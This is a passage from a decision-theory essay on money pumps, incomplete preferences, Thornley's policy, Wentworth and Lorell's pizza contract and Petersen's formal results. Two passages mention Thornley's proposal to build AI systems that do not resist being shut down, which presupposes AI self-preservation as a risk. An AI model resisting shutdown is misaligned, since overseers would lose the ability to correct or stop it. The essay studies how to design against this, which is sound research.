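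A longer tree shows that the agent must also anticipate what the policy will rule out later:

```
node 1 ─┬─ up ──── node 2 ─┬─ up ──── node 3 ─┬─ up ──── A−  (9, −1)
        │                  │                  └─ down ── B−  (−1, 9)
        │                  └─ down ── B  (0, 10)
        └─ down ── A  (10, 0)
```

By node 3 the agent has turned down both A and B, so the policy rules out A− and B− and leaves it with nothing to choose. A careless agent could easily get there. It goes up at node 1 because it has a gap between A and B, and goes up again at node 2 because it has a gap between B and A−. At node 2 it checked that going up could lead to something no worse than B, but not whether that outcome, A−, was worse than A, which it had already turned down. A more careful agent would notice that A− is worse than A and B− is worse than B, and would take B at node 2. Its preferences allow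 this, since it prefers neither A− nor B− to B.

An agent can always find a safe path through a tree with finitely many sure outcomes. It can start with any outcome, look for one it prefers, and repeat the search from there. Because its strict preferences are transitive, it never returns to an earlier outcome, so it must eventually reach one to which it prefers nothing else in the tree. If it makes the choices that lead there, the policy never rules that outcome out, and the agent never has to pass up anything it prefers. Sami Petersen later gave a general proof for a related choice rule.

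### The four offers again

The Precaution Money Pump works because an agent with gaps might choose A−− at node 2 or B− at node 4. An agent that follows Thornley's policy would choose neither.

| Node | Offer | Already turned down | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B− | A−, A−−, B | keeps A, because B− is worse than B |
| 3 | B | A−, A−− | takes B or declines |
| 2 | A−− | A− | declines, because A−− is worse than A− |
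| 1 | A− | nothing | declines, because it can still get A |

If the agent declines at node 1, it therefore ends up with A or B. It prefers A to A−, and it has a preferential gap between B and A−, so it has no reason to pay.

One of Gustafsson's own principles supports this conclusion. Besides Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, *Money-Pump Arguments* defends precautionary backward induction, which compares the outcomes the agent could reach without a further irrational choice. It forbids an option that may turn out worse than the alternative if the alternative cannot turn out worse than that option. If breaking Thornley's policy is irrational, declining at node 1 can lead only to A or B. Accepting leads to A−, which is worse than A, while neither A nor B is worse than A−. On this assumption, precautionary backward induction forbids the agent to pay, although it required payment in Gustafsson's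 original argument.

The result depends on treating a breach of the policy as irrational. If the policy were only a habit that a rational agent might lack, A−− and B− would still be among the outcomes that Gustafsson's principle covers, and the principle would still require the agent to pay.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Under the policy, the agent keeps A at node 4 because it has turned down B. But the agent can no longer get B, so under Decision-Tree Separability its earlier refusal is irrelevant. Gustafsson assumes this principle for most of his book and defends it at the end, where he discusses resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan that one would not follow if one hadn't adopted it.

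Gustafsson distinguishes six versions. In the most direct one, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to. He replies that an agent's preferences should already take account of everything it cares about, so choosing against them is irrational. In another version, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it wants to carry the plan out. Gustafsson thinks this supports the money-pump argument, since if an agent has to give up its preferences to avoid exploitation, it seems those preferences were irrational. In a third, the agent becomes unable to deviate once it has adopted the plan, like Odysseus tied to the mast. But people who make plans can usually still break them, and if the agent can bind itself, that is an extra option that the original decision tree doesn't contain.

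The fourth version gives the agent a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson thinks this preference should be counted among the agent's other preferences. That leads to the fifth version, where outcomes include facts about how the agent reached them. B− after turning down B might then be worse than A, even though B− on its own is not. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake, and that by node 4 the loss of B is a sunk cost.

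The economist Mark Machina used a family example to argue that the past can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson agrees that the mother's preference is reasonable, but explains it by a difference in the outcomes. Giving the treat to Benjamin after the toss would be unfair, and the mother cares about fairness. Gustafsson sees no comparable value in avoiding an outcome merely because something better was available earlier.

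These replies are weak objections to Thornley's policy. The agent follows it without choosing against a preference, revising a preference, losing the ability to do otherwise, or describing the outcomes in finer detail. The sixth version is much closer to Thornley's policy.

### The Conservative Approach

Under what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, an agent that has adopted a plan follows it as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. This helps an agent with gaps, because if it plans to decline all four offers and keep A, it never prefers to abandon the plan. It doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences in the Upfront Money Pump, because that agent would prefer to deviate. Gustafsson grants that the Conservative Approach would block his argument for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it.

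The conservative policy is stricter than Thornley's for an agent with a plan and looser for an agent without one. A conservative agent that plans to keep A must refuse B at node 3, while Thornley's agent may change course and take B. But a conservative agent that has made no plan might end up with A−− or B−. Thornley's agent needs no plan because it only has to remember which options it has turned down.

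Gustafsson's reply concerns node 4, where the agent has planned to keep A but can take B− instead. When the agent made the plan, it didn't prefer ending with A to ending with B−. It presumably rejected the plan ending with B− only because another plan would have given it B. That reason no longer applies at node 4, because B is no longer available. Gustafsson concludes that taking B− would not be irrational, though it would make the agent's earlier refusal of B look irrational.

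This reply also applies to Thornley's policy, since it rules out B− only because of B. But the comparison with sunk costs is imperfect. In the usual examples, concern with the past makes people act against what they now want, as when someone who would rather leave a bad film stays because they paid for the ticket. The agent that keeps A at node 4 doesn't prefer B− to A, so it can base its choice on the past without acting against its preferences.

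Gustafsson need not deny this. On his view, neither keeping A at node 4 nor taking B− there is irrational. His pump depends only on the claim about B−, which the agent's present preferences support. To reject that claim, a defender of the policy has to explain how an option can be irrational when the agent doesn't prefer anything else on offer. The defender would have to say that the choice completes a series that leaves the agent with B− when it could have had B. Gustafsson accepts that the series is irrational, but he places the mistake at node 3, where the agent could still have taken B.

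Both positions have an awkward consequence. If Gustafsson is right, an agent that reliably follows the policy acts irrationally when it declines the first offer, even if it then takes B and was always certain to avoid A−− and B−. If the policy is a rational requirement, two agents with the same preferences and the same remaining options can differ in what they may rationally choose because one refused an option earlier.

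Gustafsson traces the Conservative Approach to Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). That article rejects the separability of preferences and defends "wise choice", in which an agent uses foresight and may adjust its preferences to its plan. If an agent with a gap came to prefer A to B− after turning down B, Gustafsson would reply that it had given up the gap, as he does to other proposals to revise preferences. The Conservative Approach avoids this reply because only the agent's choices, not its preferences, depend on its plan. Critics of Thornley's policy dispute whether this difference is real.

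Gustafsson finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz thinks that breaking such a plan is irrational. According to Gustafsson, Rabinowicz stresses that an agent can rationally expect to keep to its plan at later nodes. This weaker claim is enough for an agent that uses ordinary backward induction, because the agent predicts that it will refuse A−− and B− and so sees no reason to pay at node 1. But Gustafsson holds that certainty about a later choice doesn't excuse an agent from taking precautions. So Rabinowicz's point explains why the agent would decline to pay, but it doesn't settle whether declining is rational.

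### Choosing and picking

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley tries to explain how a past choice could make a difference without overriding the agent's preferences. He uses a puzzle from Brian Hedden in which someone has a preferential gap between two holidays, scuba diving and a safari. Adding $50 to either holiday makes it better, but doesn't make the person prefer it to the other. On Monday the person puts $50 in either the box with the safari tickets or the box with the scuba tickets. On Tuesday they take one of the boxes.

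Suppose the money goes in the safari box. On Tuesday the person then chooses between a safari with $50 and scuba diving without it, and has no preference between them. But if they take the scuba box, they get no money, when they could have put the $50 in that box on Monday. The puzzle has the same structure as Hammond's tree. A and B are the two holidays with the money, and A− and B− are the same holidays without it.

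Two utility functions can show how the mistake becomes tempting. On Monday, both functions rank scuba diving with the money above scuba diving without it, so putting the money in the safari box and then going diving is not the best plan under either function. But once the money is in the safari box, scuba diving with the money is no longer possible, and the function that favours scuba diving ranks the box without the money first among the remaining options.

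Bradley presents the puzzle as a conflict between three claims: that rational preferences can be incomplete, that an option is permissible if the agent prefers no other available option to it, and that taking the box without the money is impermissible. Hedden seems to reject the third claim, while Martin Peterson and Adam Elga reject the first. Bradley rejects the second and keeps the other two.

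Bradley's alternative has two levels. The agent first uses its preferences to eliminate any option worse than another still available. If several unranked options remain, it has to pick one, much as a shopper picks one of many identical soup cans. Any way of picking will do when the options are equally good, but Bradley thinks some ways are more rational than others when there is a preferential gap, and that the agent should then pick consistently with its earlier choices. Putting the money in the safari box commits the agent to taking that box, even if it never consciously made a plan. He compares this to assertion, which commits a speaker to the logical consequences of what they say, including ones they haven't thought of.

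Elga objects that, under planning solutions, someone who never faced Monday's choice could take either of the same two boxes, so the requirement changes even though the options and the agent's preferences do not. Bradley answers that past choices affect only picking, and that separability can still govern choices that the agent's preferences settle. Hedden defends separability more generally, arguing that rationality should depend only on an agent's current mental state. But an agent that remembers putting money in the safari box is in a different mental state from one that does not. Hedden's argument therefore counts against Thornley's policy only if what is rational must not depend on such memories.

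Bradley justifies picking consistently on practical grounds. The person has to take one of the boxes, their preferences give no reason against the one with the money, and a general habit of honouring earlier choices keeps them from losing free money. He compares this to a policy of exercising regularly, which has benefits even though missing one Tuesday hardly matters.

This reply to Gustafsson is incomplete. *Money-Pump Arguments* already distinguishes between an option that is permitted and one that is merely not irrational, and Gustafsson thinks that options with a gap between them are merely not irrational. He can therefore accept that an option is not permissible just because nothing better is on offer. To stop his argument, Bradley would have to show that picking B− after turning down B is irrational. But Bradley leaves open whether the consistent option is obligatory, merely recommended,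 or favoured in some weaker sense. A weak recommendation would not be enough, because taking B− could then be unwise without being irrational. Bradley also cannot avoid Gustafsson's separability by restricting it to choosing, because Gustafsson explicitly counts picking as a kind of choosing.

Bradley argues that consistent picking works in cases like the holiday puzzle, where each remaining option is best on at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. The agent can follow any series of choices that one of these completions recommends, because it will always be free to pick the next step. He leaves a more general result for later work.

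### What an agent must do and what it would do

Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires completeness, while the conclusion of the argument about AI is a prediction that advanced agents will have complete preferences. In a footnote to *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley points out that this prediction requires a different version of separability. The premise must be that an advanced agent's actual dispositions to choose will not depend on parts of the decision tree it can no longer reach.

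The argument about sunk costs does not support this assumption. Even if an agent at node 4 could take B− without being irrational, it might reliably keep A. Rationality doesn't require a shopper to always take the leftmost of several identical soup cans, but anyone who knows the shopper has this habit can predict which can they will take. For the prediction about AI, it is enough that an agent can follow Thornley's policy and has some reason to. The reason is that the policy prevents dominated outcomes without ever making the agent give up something it prefers. Someone who thinks advanced agents would not follow the policy needs evidence about how such agents make decisions.

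The policy uses memory, and one commenter asked Thornley to consider this drawback and whether an agent could put the memory to better use. But the agent only needs to remember refused options that are not worse than another refused option. For example, if it has turned down both A− and A−−, it can forget A−−, because anything worse than A−− is also worse than A−. The list could still grow long if the agent cares about many things that it can't rank against each other.

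Thornley later became less sure that the argument about AI can assume agents know in advance which trades they will be offered. A commenter had described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. The agent first chooses between A and C. If it takes C, an exploiter offers it B for a penny and then A for another penny. An agent that foresees these offers takes A at the start, but one that doesn't might take C and end up with A minus two cents. Thornley conceded that this may be a reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences.

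Transitivity also makes the policy safer for an agent with no foresight. Suppose the agent faces a series of simple swaps between sure outcomes and can always keep what it has. It accepts anything it prefers to its current holding and rejects anything worse than an option it has given up or turned down. These two rules could conflict only if a new offer were better than its holding but worse than some earlier option. By transitivity, its holding would then be worse than that earlier option, and the policy would already have stopped it from reaching that position. Such an agent could judge the four offers in the Precaution Money Pump one at a time, without knowing what came next, and still end up with A or B. It needs to know the decision tree when giving something up leads to a new set of options and it can't keep what it had.

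## Whether escaping the pump means completing one's preferences

Thornley's policy requires an agent that has traded A for B to refuse A−, which is what an agent that prefers B to A− would do. In 2023 several critics concluded that the policy gradually turns incomplete preferences into complete ones rather than protecting them. John Wentworth and David Lorell went further and argued that an agent with preferential gaps would do better to complete its preferences before any offers arrive.

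### Behaviour after a refusal

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Thornley's post, distinguished between how an agent represents its preferences and how it appears to behave. Thornley's agent has a memory and gaps in its preferences, but Steiner argued that to an outside observer it seems to assign equal value to whichever options it happened to choose between first. If the agent has already run for a long time when somebody tests it, its preferences will look complete.

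Another commenter said that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so it makes no difference whether an agent decides as it goes along or has a full ranking stored in a database. A third asked how adopting a policy of always choosing B over A− differs from coming to prefer B to A−.

Thornley conceded part of this. The agent's preferences become complete for practical purposes once, for every pair of options with a gap between them, it has turned down something it prefers to one of the two. Turning down A settles the choice between A− and B, but the choice between A and B stays open until the agent turns down something better than one of them, such as A+. This process might take a very long time to finish, or never finish. Sami Petersen later proved bounds on how far it goes.

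Thornley did not accept the black-box view. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about series of trades. Predicting that it will stop trading therefore requires an assumption about what its preferences concern, and given that assumption, its behaviour can count as evidence of a gap.

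His answer to the third critic depends on the meaning of "prefer". If preferring B to A− only means reliably choosing B over A−, then following the policy does create a preference. Thornley suggested a stricter definition, on which the agent must also take opportunities to shift probability from A− to B. An agent might reliably refuse A− after giving up A, but not care how likely each outcome is when it chooses between lotteries.

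The critic replied that such an agent would be open to a probabilistic money pump, and an example using the two utility functions from the background section confirms this. Suppose the agent can keep A (10, 0) or go on to choose between two lotteries. The first gives A− (9, −1) with 80% probability and B (0, 10) with 20%, and the second reverses these odds. The policy allows the agent to go on and take the first lottery, whose expected scores are (7.2, 1.2), because it beats A on the second function.

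But the agent could have done better by randomising at the start, keeping A with probability 75% and otherwise going on to take the lottery that mostly yields B. That plan has the same 20% chance of B, but a 75% chance of A and only a 5% chance of A−, so its expected scores are (7.95, 1.95). To avoid such losses, an agent that can randomise has to compare randomised plans too, and after giving up A it has to take the lottery with the higher chance of B. So within a single decision tree it does have to care about shifting probability from A− to B, and Thornley's stricter definition gives him less leeway than he needs.

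### Observing a gap from outside

Thornley also described a way to detect a gap. Suppose we know that an agent prefers A plus a dollar to A. We offer it a choice between A and B, and it takes A. We then offer to swap A for B, and it accepts. Thornley infers that it has no strict preference between them, so it is indifferent or has a gap. Finally, we offer A plus a dollar in exchange for B. An indifferent agent would accept, so an agent that declines must have a gap.

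The inference is sound if the agent judges each offer separately. But an agent with foresight might strictly prefer B to A plus a dollar and still take A at first because it knows it can swap later. It would make the same three choices, yet its preferences could be complete. One commenter raised this problem for a similar example of Thornley's, noting that an agent need not take the shortest route to the outcome it likes best.

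If we hid the later offers, so that the agent treated each one as the last, the test would fail in a different way. An agent that ranked A first, changed its mind, and now ranks B above A plus a dollar would also pass, and so would one that becomes attached to whatever it acquired most recently. The choices of Thornley's agent also depend on history, so an observer can't rule out these explanations by assuming that history doesn't matter.

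Separate runs are better evidence. Suppose we restart the agent before each choice, so that its earlier refusals can't explain what it chooses. Thornley says that an agent with a gap can reliably choose A+ over A, yet choose randomly between A+ and B and between A and B. No fixed utility function produces this pattern. If the agent sometimes takes B over A+, B must have at least as much utility as A+, and therefore more than A. But then the agent would never take A over B. This version of the test requires an agent that someone can restart or copy.

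The critics are still right about any single run through a tree of sure outcomes. If the agent prefers nothing else in the tree to the outcome it ends with, there is always a utility function that respects its strict preferences and ranks that outcome first. But the next run may require a different function, so the agent's dispositions do not fit complete preferences even though its behavior on any one occasion does.

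Writers still state the coherence argument in an "as if" form, claiming that any agent that reliably avoids dominated strategies must behave as if a utility function represented its preferences. Thornley has objected to one such statement, and he thinks the controversy over his post has mostly been resolved in his favour. His objection is correct if the claim is about the agent's dispositions, as it must be to predict behaviour in new situations.

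### Wentworth's committee

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth described an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for a pepperoni one. He saw nothing wrong with this agent. It isn't necessarily exploitable, even though no utility function over toppings describes it.

He modelled it as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so each vetoes the swap the other wants. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, though complicated preferences may need many members. The members correspond to the utility functions in the background section. The veto adds a bias towards the status quo, since the committee keeps what it has whenever there is a gap.

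Wentworth was especially interested in financial markets. A market's past trades determine how wealth is divided among its traders, and this affects what the market as a whole buys or sells next. He thought that a market could therefore lack a utility function of its own and still be impossible to exploit. He also suggested that human behaviour might approximate the choices of such a committee.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded Wentworth that this was wrong. Wentworth's model let traders exchange goods but not sign contracts, and Soares argued that contracts would turn the market into a utility maximiser. Neither developed the point for more than a year. Then Thornley entered a contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and Wentworth went back to the argument. He and Lorell set it out in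 *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

### The pizza contract

John and David, named after the two authors, have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive, say, three offers to exchange their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

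Before the offers begin, John and David can sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. John will allow a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David will allow a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

This might be a bad deal for one of them. If opportunities to replace anchovy with pepperoni came up much more often than opportunities to replace mushroom with anchovy, David would lose a lot of anchovy and get little in return. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make the contract random. At signing, a chance process decides whether each veto is given up, with the probabilities set so that the probability of ending up with anchovy doesn't change. The contract then only shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

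The post doesn't work out the probabilities, but one case is easy to calculate. Suppose John and David start with cheese, and each of the three offers is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. Under the right contract, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9.

| Final pizza | With both vetoes | With the random contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
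| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract moves 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Each of them gets one more unit of utility from pepperoni than from mushroom, so their expected utilities both rise from 3.024 to 3.072. Keeping both vetoes is therefore a dominated strategy.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this case. They call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one state to another but has no preference between either of them and some third state. This is close to Gustafsson's stipulation that a real gap must survive some souring. If a system's preferences are strongly incomplete, a random completion like the pizza contract can shift probability from a worse state to a better one. If they are not, we can group the states between which the system has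 no preference, rank the groups, and number them in order to get utilities. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximiser has no reason to change its preferences further, and that any system which avoids dominated strategies will end up as one.

They present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof, and list several problems. John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, in which case there may be no pair of probabilities that suits both. A pizza can also be worth having for what it can be traded for later. If many vegetarians want to trade sausage for mushroom, John and David should accept mushroom even though neither likes it much, so the argument should use the value of holding each pizza at each moment. The setup is also odd because John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract.

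The utilities they construct also only rank the states in order of preference. They don't determine how the system would compare a sure anchovy pizza with a gamble between sausage and cheese. Even if the argument works as intended, it doesn't by itself establish the completeness axiom, which covers lotteries as well as sure outcomes.

### Whether the gap or the veto causes the loss

Thornley replied that the loss comes from the way John and David make decisions. They follow what he called a myopic veto rule, under which the agent turns down a trade whenever the new option is worse than its current one on any of its utility functions, whatever might follow. He agreed that this rule leads to dominated strategies. If mushroom is A, anchovy is B and pepperoni is A+, the rule causes the missed improvement described in the previous section.

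He proposed a different rule, which he named Caprice after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. The agent must not make a series of trades if another available series does at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest. This rule implies Thornley's policy about refused options. It also implies that the agent won't settle on an option now if it will be able to settle on a better one later. An agent that follows the rule and knows that anchovy can lead to pepperoni won't stay with mushroom, so it has nothing to gain from a contract.

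A short-sighted agent can't apply this rule. But Thornley argued that it has no incentive to complete its preferences either, because it doesn't know what it missed. He compared it to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent would change only if something with more foresight changed it, such as a designer or a training process. Wentworth and Lorell had mentioned this possibility. Thornley considered it an interesting result, but not a defence of the traditional coherence argument, in which an advanced agent sees that it is liable to pursue dominated strategies and changes its own behaviour.

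He added that a far-sighted designer might not gain from completing the agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent will have to choose between A and B. There is a 50% chance that taking B would lead to an offer of A+; otherwise, taking A would lead to an offer of B+. The agent misses an improvement if it takes A in the first case or B in the second. If it takes A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% whatever p is. If the first case has a probability of 60% instead, making the agent always take B reduces that chance to 40%, and only foresight could reduce it further.

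Wentworth answered that the real difficulty is uncertainty about future trades, rather than foresight. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they can plan ahead, but they don't know whether a chance to get pepperoni will follow. Wentworth thought small decision trees were a poor model of the world and that the Caprice Rule exploited their defects.

Thornley extended the rule to uncertain offers. Suppose the agent can swap A for B, and if it does, there is a 50% chance that someone will then offer it A+ for B. If it would accept that offer, swapping gives it equal chances of A+ and B, and it can compare this lottery with A. If it prefers one, it takes that one. If it has no preference, neither choice is dominated in Thornley's sense, although a critic who compares outcomes state by state may disagree.

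The pizza figures support Thornley here. John and David don't know which offers will come, but they know the probabilities, and keeping both vetoes is worse for both of them than acting as the random contract prescribes, so the Caprice Rule already forbids it. They can get the whole benefit by choosing a better plan for these three offers, without committing to rank anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni on any other occasion. Wentworth's objection is stronger if the agent can't estimate the probabilities, but then John and David couldn't set the terms of the random contract either.

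Wentworth also observed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping the gaps in its preferences and filling them. He suspected that this was because most trades have no chance of occurring in small trees, and that in a larger world the agent would usually benefit from filling the gaps. Another reply compared the Caprice Rule to completing preferences lazily, settling each comparison only when a choice requires it.

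An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to protect that preference, since without it the agent might later choose Y. Thornley acknowledged, as a limitation, that an agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason to protect the gap. If it came to prefer X, it would choose X, and nothing in its present preferences counts against that. The philosopher Tim L. Williamson has argued that agents with gaps will often want to keep them, because filling one leads to choices among other options that look bad by the agent's present standards. The short version of this argument did not convince Thornley.

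So avoiding dominated strategies doesn't require complete preferences, because an agent can follow the Caprice Rule instead. But the rule gives the agent no reason to keep its preferences incomplete, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent's preferential gaps will last.

### Paying to avoid later offers

The previous section mentioned an agent with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A, which violate transitivity as well as completeness. One commenter tried to pump this agent by selling it B and then A, for a penny each, after it had chosen C over A. Thornley first replied that an agent with foresight would take A immediately.

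The commenter then added a one-cent charge for choosing A at the start. The agent still takes A, because it expects that choosing C would leave it with A minus two cents. If it could instead have A or C for nothing, with no further offers, it might take either. Adding opportunities to trade after C has made the agent avoid C, even at the cost of a penny, so it seems to be paying to keep options away from itself.

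Thornley found this behaviour strange and was inclined to call it irrational. But he denied that it was a dominated strategy, because the agent doesn't end up with something worse than another available outcome in either situation. The agent can get A for free in the second situation but not in the first. He thought there were probably no money pumps for transitivity either, though he cared more about defending the claim for completeness. The commenter thought that paying to avoid options was close enough to a dominated strategy to keep transitivity as a requirement. Someone else pointed out that people often pay to limit their own options in negotiations.

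The negotiation comparison is weak because a negotiator limits their options to influence somebody else, whereas this agent is protecting itself from its own later choices. If the agent chose C without foreseeing the offers, Thornley's policy would prevent the loss by forbidding B minus a penny, which is worse than the A it turned down. But the agent prefers B minus a penny to C, so following the policy would mean acting against a strict preference.

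### A utility function drawn at random

The same commenter suggested how an agent might behave if we kept transitivity and gave up completeness. It would act as if it picked a utility function at random before a game began, then followed that function for the whole game. The functions it might pick would determine its strict preferences and gaps by the unanimity rule from the background section. Thornley liked the conjecture and said it roughly matched a published theorem.

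The idea fits the schemes discussed so far. As earlier sections showed, an agent that keeps to either of the two functions ends up with A or B in both Chang's tree and the Precaution Money Pump. If the last offer in Chang's tree is A+ instead of A−, the agent ends up with A+ or B, never A. The agent must keep to one function, because if it drew a new one at every node, it might give up A under the second function and then take A− under the first.

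But not every agent that follows Thornley's policy behaves like this. Suppose the agent can choose between A, B and the outcome C = (4, 4) from the background section. The policy allows it to take C, because of the gaps between C and the other two. Yet C does not score highest on either function or on any weighted average of them, since every such average gives A or B at least 5. To make the conjecture fit, we have to exclude C on the ground that a coin toss between A and B is better on both functions. Excluding C is reasonable for an agent that satisfies independence and can toss a coin. Lederman, who gives up independence because of cases like this one, would not accept it.

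If we count randomised plans as alternatives, the geometry of the Complete Class Theorem supports something close to the conjecture, with the two functions in place of rain and dry weather. A plan that no other plan dominates then maximises some weighted sum of the functions, so in any one tree the agent acts as if it were maximising that sum. This result takes the two functions as given, whereas a coherence theorem in Thornley's sense would have to show that any agent that avoids dominated strategies must have preferences of this form.

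The length of a game also matters. If the agent draws a utility function once and keeps it forever, it is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and an observer who sees a gap just doesn't know which function it drew. If it draws a new function for each game, its choices across games reveal the gap, but an exploiter can give it B for A in one game and A− for B in the next. Thornley's agent avoids that loss by remembering what it refused in earlier games, which settles some of its later choices and leaves the others open.

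## Petersen's formal results on agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley proved that, in a tree with two nodes, his policy never conflicts with a strict preference, and he used examples to extend this to longer trees. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the economic theorist Sami Petersen proved results about a similar rule for decision trees of any finite size, including trees where chance decides some steps. Petersen also asked how many of an agent's gaps remain in its behaviour if it follows such a rule for a long time. He was replying to Wentworth and Lorell and wanted to support Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

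Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An opportunistic agent also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely permit it to. For example, an agent that keeps A when it could have had A+ may be unexploitable, but it isn't opportunistic. Petersen calls an agent that meets both standards "invulnerable".

### Suzumura consistency

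Most of the results assume Suzumura consistency instead of transitivity. This weaker condition, from the background section, rules out cycles of weak preferences that contain a strict one, so if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then the agent doesn't strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁.

An agent with A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A fails this test, because B ≽ C ≽ A although it strictly prefers A to B. An agent with A ≻ B ≻ C and a preferential gap between A and C violates transitivity but passes the test, because no chain of weak preferences leads from C back to A.

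Petersen takes the condition from Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. (Seamus Bradley, who wrote about the holiday puzzle, is a different philosopher.) Richard Bradley thinks that if rational preferences can be incomplete, transitivity asks too much, because it can force an agent to compare things it has no basis for comparing. In his example, a teacher knows only roughly how well three students have done:

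| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping scores in a subject as level. Ann is ahead of Bob in maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks her above him. Bob and Carol each lead in one subject, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. In Bradley's view, the teacher may do that but doesn't have to.

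The example is open to doubt. Two students who each lead in one subject look more like a typical gap than a tie, and if the teacher left Bob and Carol unranked too, her ranking would be transitive. But Petersen's main results don't depend on the example. Transitive preferences are always Suzumura consistent, so the results also cover agents like the one with two utility functions.

### Strong Maximality

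The textbook choice rule permits an agent to choose only options that are at least as preferred as every other. If the agent has a preferential gap between A and B, this rule excludes both. The usual replacement, Maximality, permits any option unless the agent strictly prefers another available option to it.

Suppose the teacher has one prize to award. Maximality excludes Bob, because the teacher ranks Ann above him, but permits Carol. Bradley finds it odd to permit Carol and not Bob when the teacher ranks them equal. He proposes Strong Maximality, under which the agent first rules out every option it ranks strictly below another. It then rules out any option it ranks equal to one already ruled out, and repeats this step until it can rule out no more. This rules out Bob, then Carol, so Ann gets the prize.

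Bradley proved that this procedure always leaves at least one option from a finite set if and only if the agent is Suzumura consistent. For example, if an agent has the inconsistent preferences A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A, the procedure eliminates B because the agent prefers A, then C because the agent is indifferent between B and C, and then A because the agent is indifferent between A and C. Bradley also proved that Strong Maximality and ordinary Maximality agree whenever preferences are transitive. For the agent with two utility functions, both rules eliminate exactly the options that another option beats under the unanimity rule.

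### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Strong Maximality is not enough to prevent money pumps in a series of choices. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, an agent that has given up A chooses between A− and B. It has a preferential gap between them, so Strong Maximality permits either, and the agent may end up with A− even though it prefers A.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality or DSM, applies to plans. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every node it may reach. At any node, the agent may follow a plan only if:

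- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available; and
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy earlier.

How choiceworthy a plan is in (b) depends on whether it was acceptable when the agent could still choose any plan in the tree. "More choiceworthy" can't simply mean "strictly preferred", or the rule would have no effect in this pump, since the agent doesn't prefer B to A−.

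| Plan | Result | At node 1 | At node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | acceptable | no longer available |
| Give up A, take B | B | acceptable | acceptable |
| Give up A, take A− | A− | struck out, because A is better | meets (a), fails (b) |

At node 2 the agent has two plans that meet condition (a). Only one of them was acceptable from the start, so the agent takes B.

The Precaution Money Pump has five possible outcomes. The agent prefers A to A− and A−−, and B to B−, so DSM permits only A and B. The agent declines the first offer and never pays.

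Condition (b) only breaks ties between plans that are acceptable now, so the agent never has to choose against a strict preference. The agent also always has a permissible option, which it may not have under Thornley's policy. If it passes up A because it wrongly expects A+, and then finds only A− and A−−, DSM lets it take A−, the better of the two.

### What the propositions prove

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should plan, so Petersen proved results for several kinds of planner.

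| How the agent chooses | Assumptions besides Suzumura consistency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One offer at a time, by Strong Maximality | no chance events | no forcing pump works |
| Re-plans at every node, by DSM | no chance events | it ends only with outcomes that were acceptable at the start |
| Re-plans at every node, by DSM | stable preferences; chances don't depend on what it plans to do afterwards | acceptable plans stay acceptable, and no others become so |
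| Backward induction, by Strong Maximality | none | it may miss the acceptable outcomes |
| Backward induction, by DSM | no chance events | it ends with an acceptable outcome |
| Backward induction, by DSM | stable preferences | acceptable plans stay acceptable, and no others become so |

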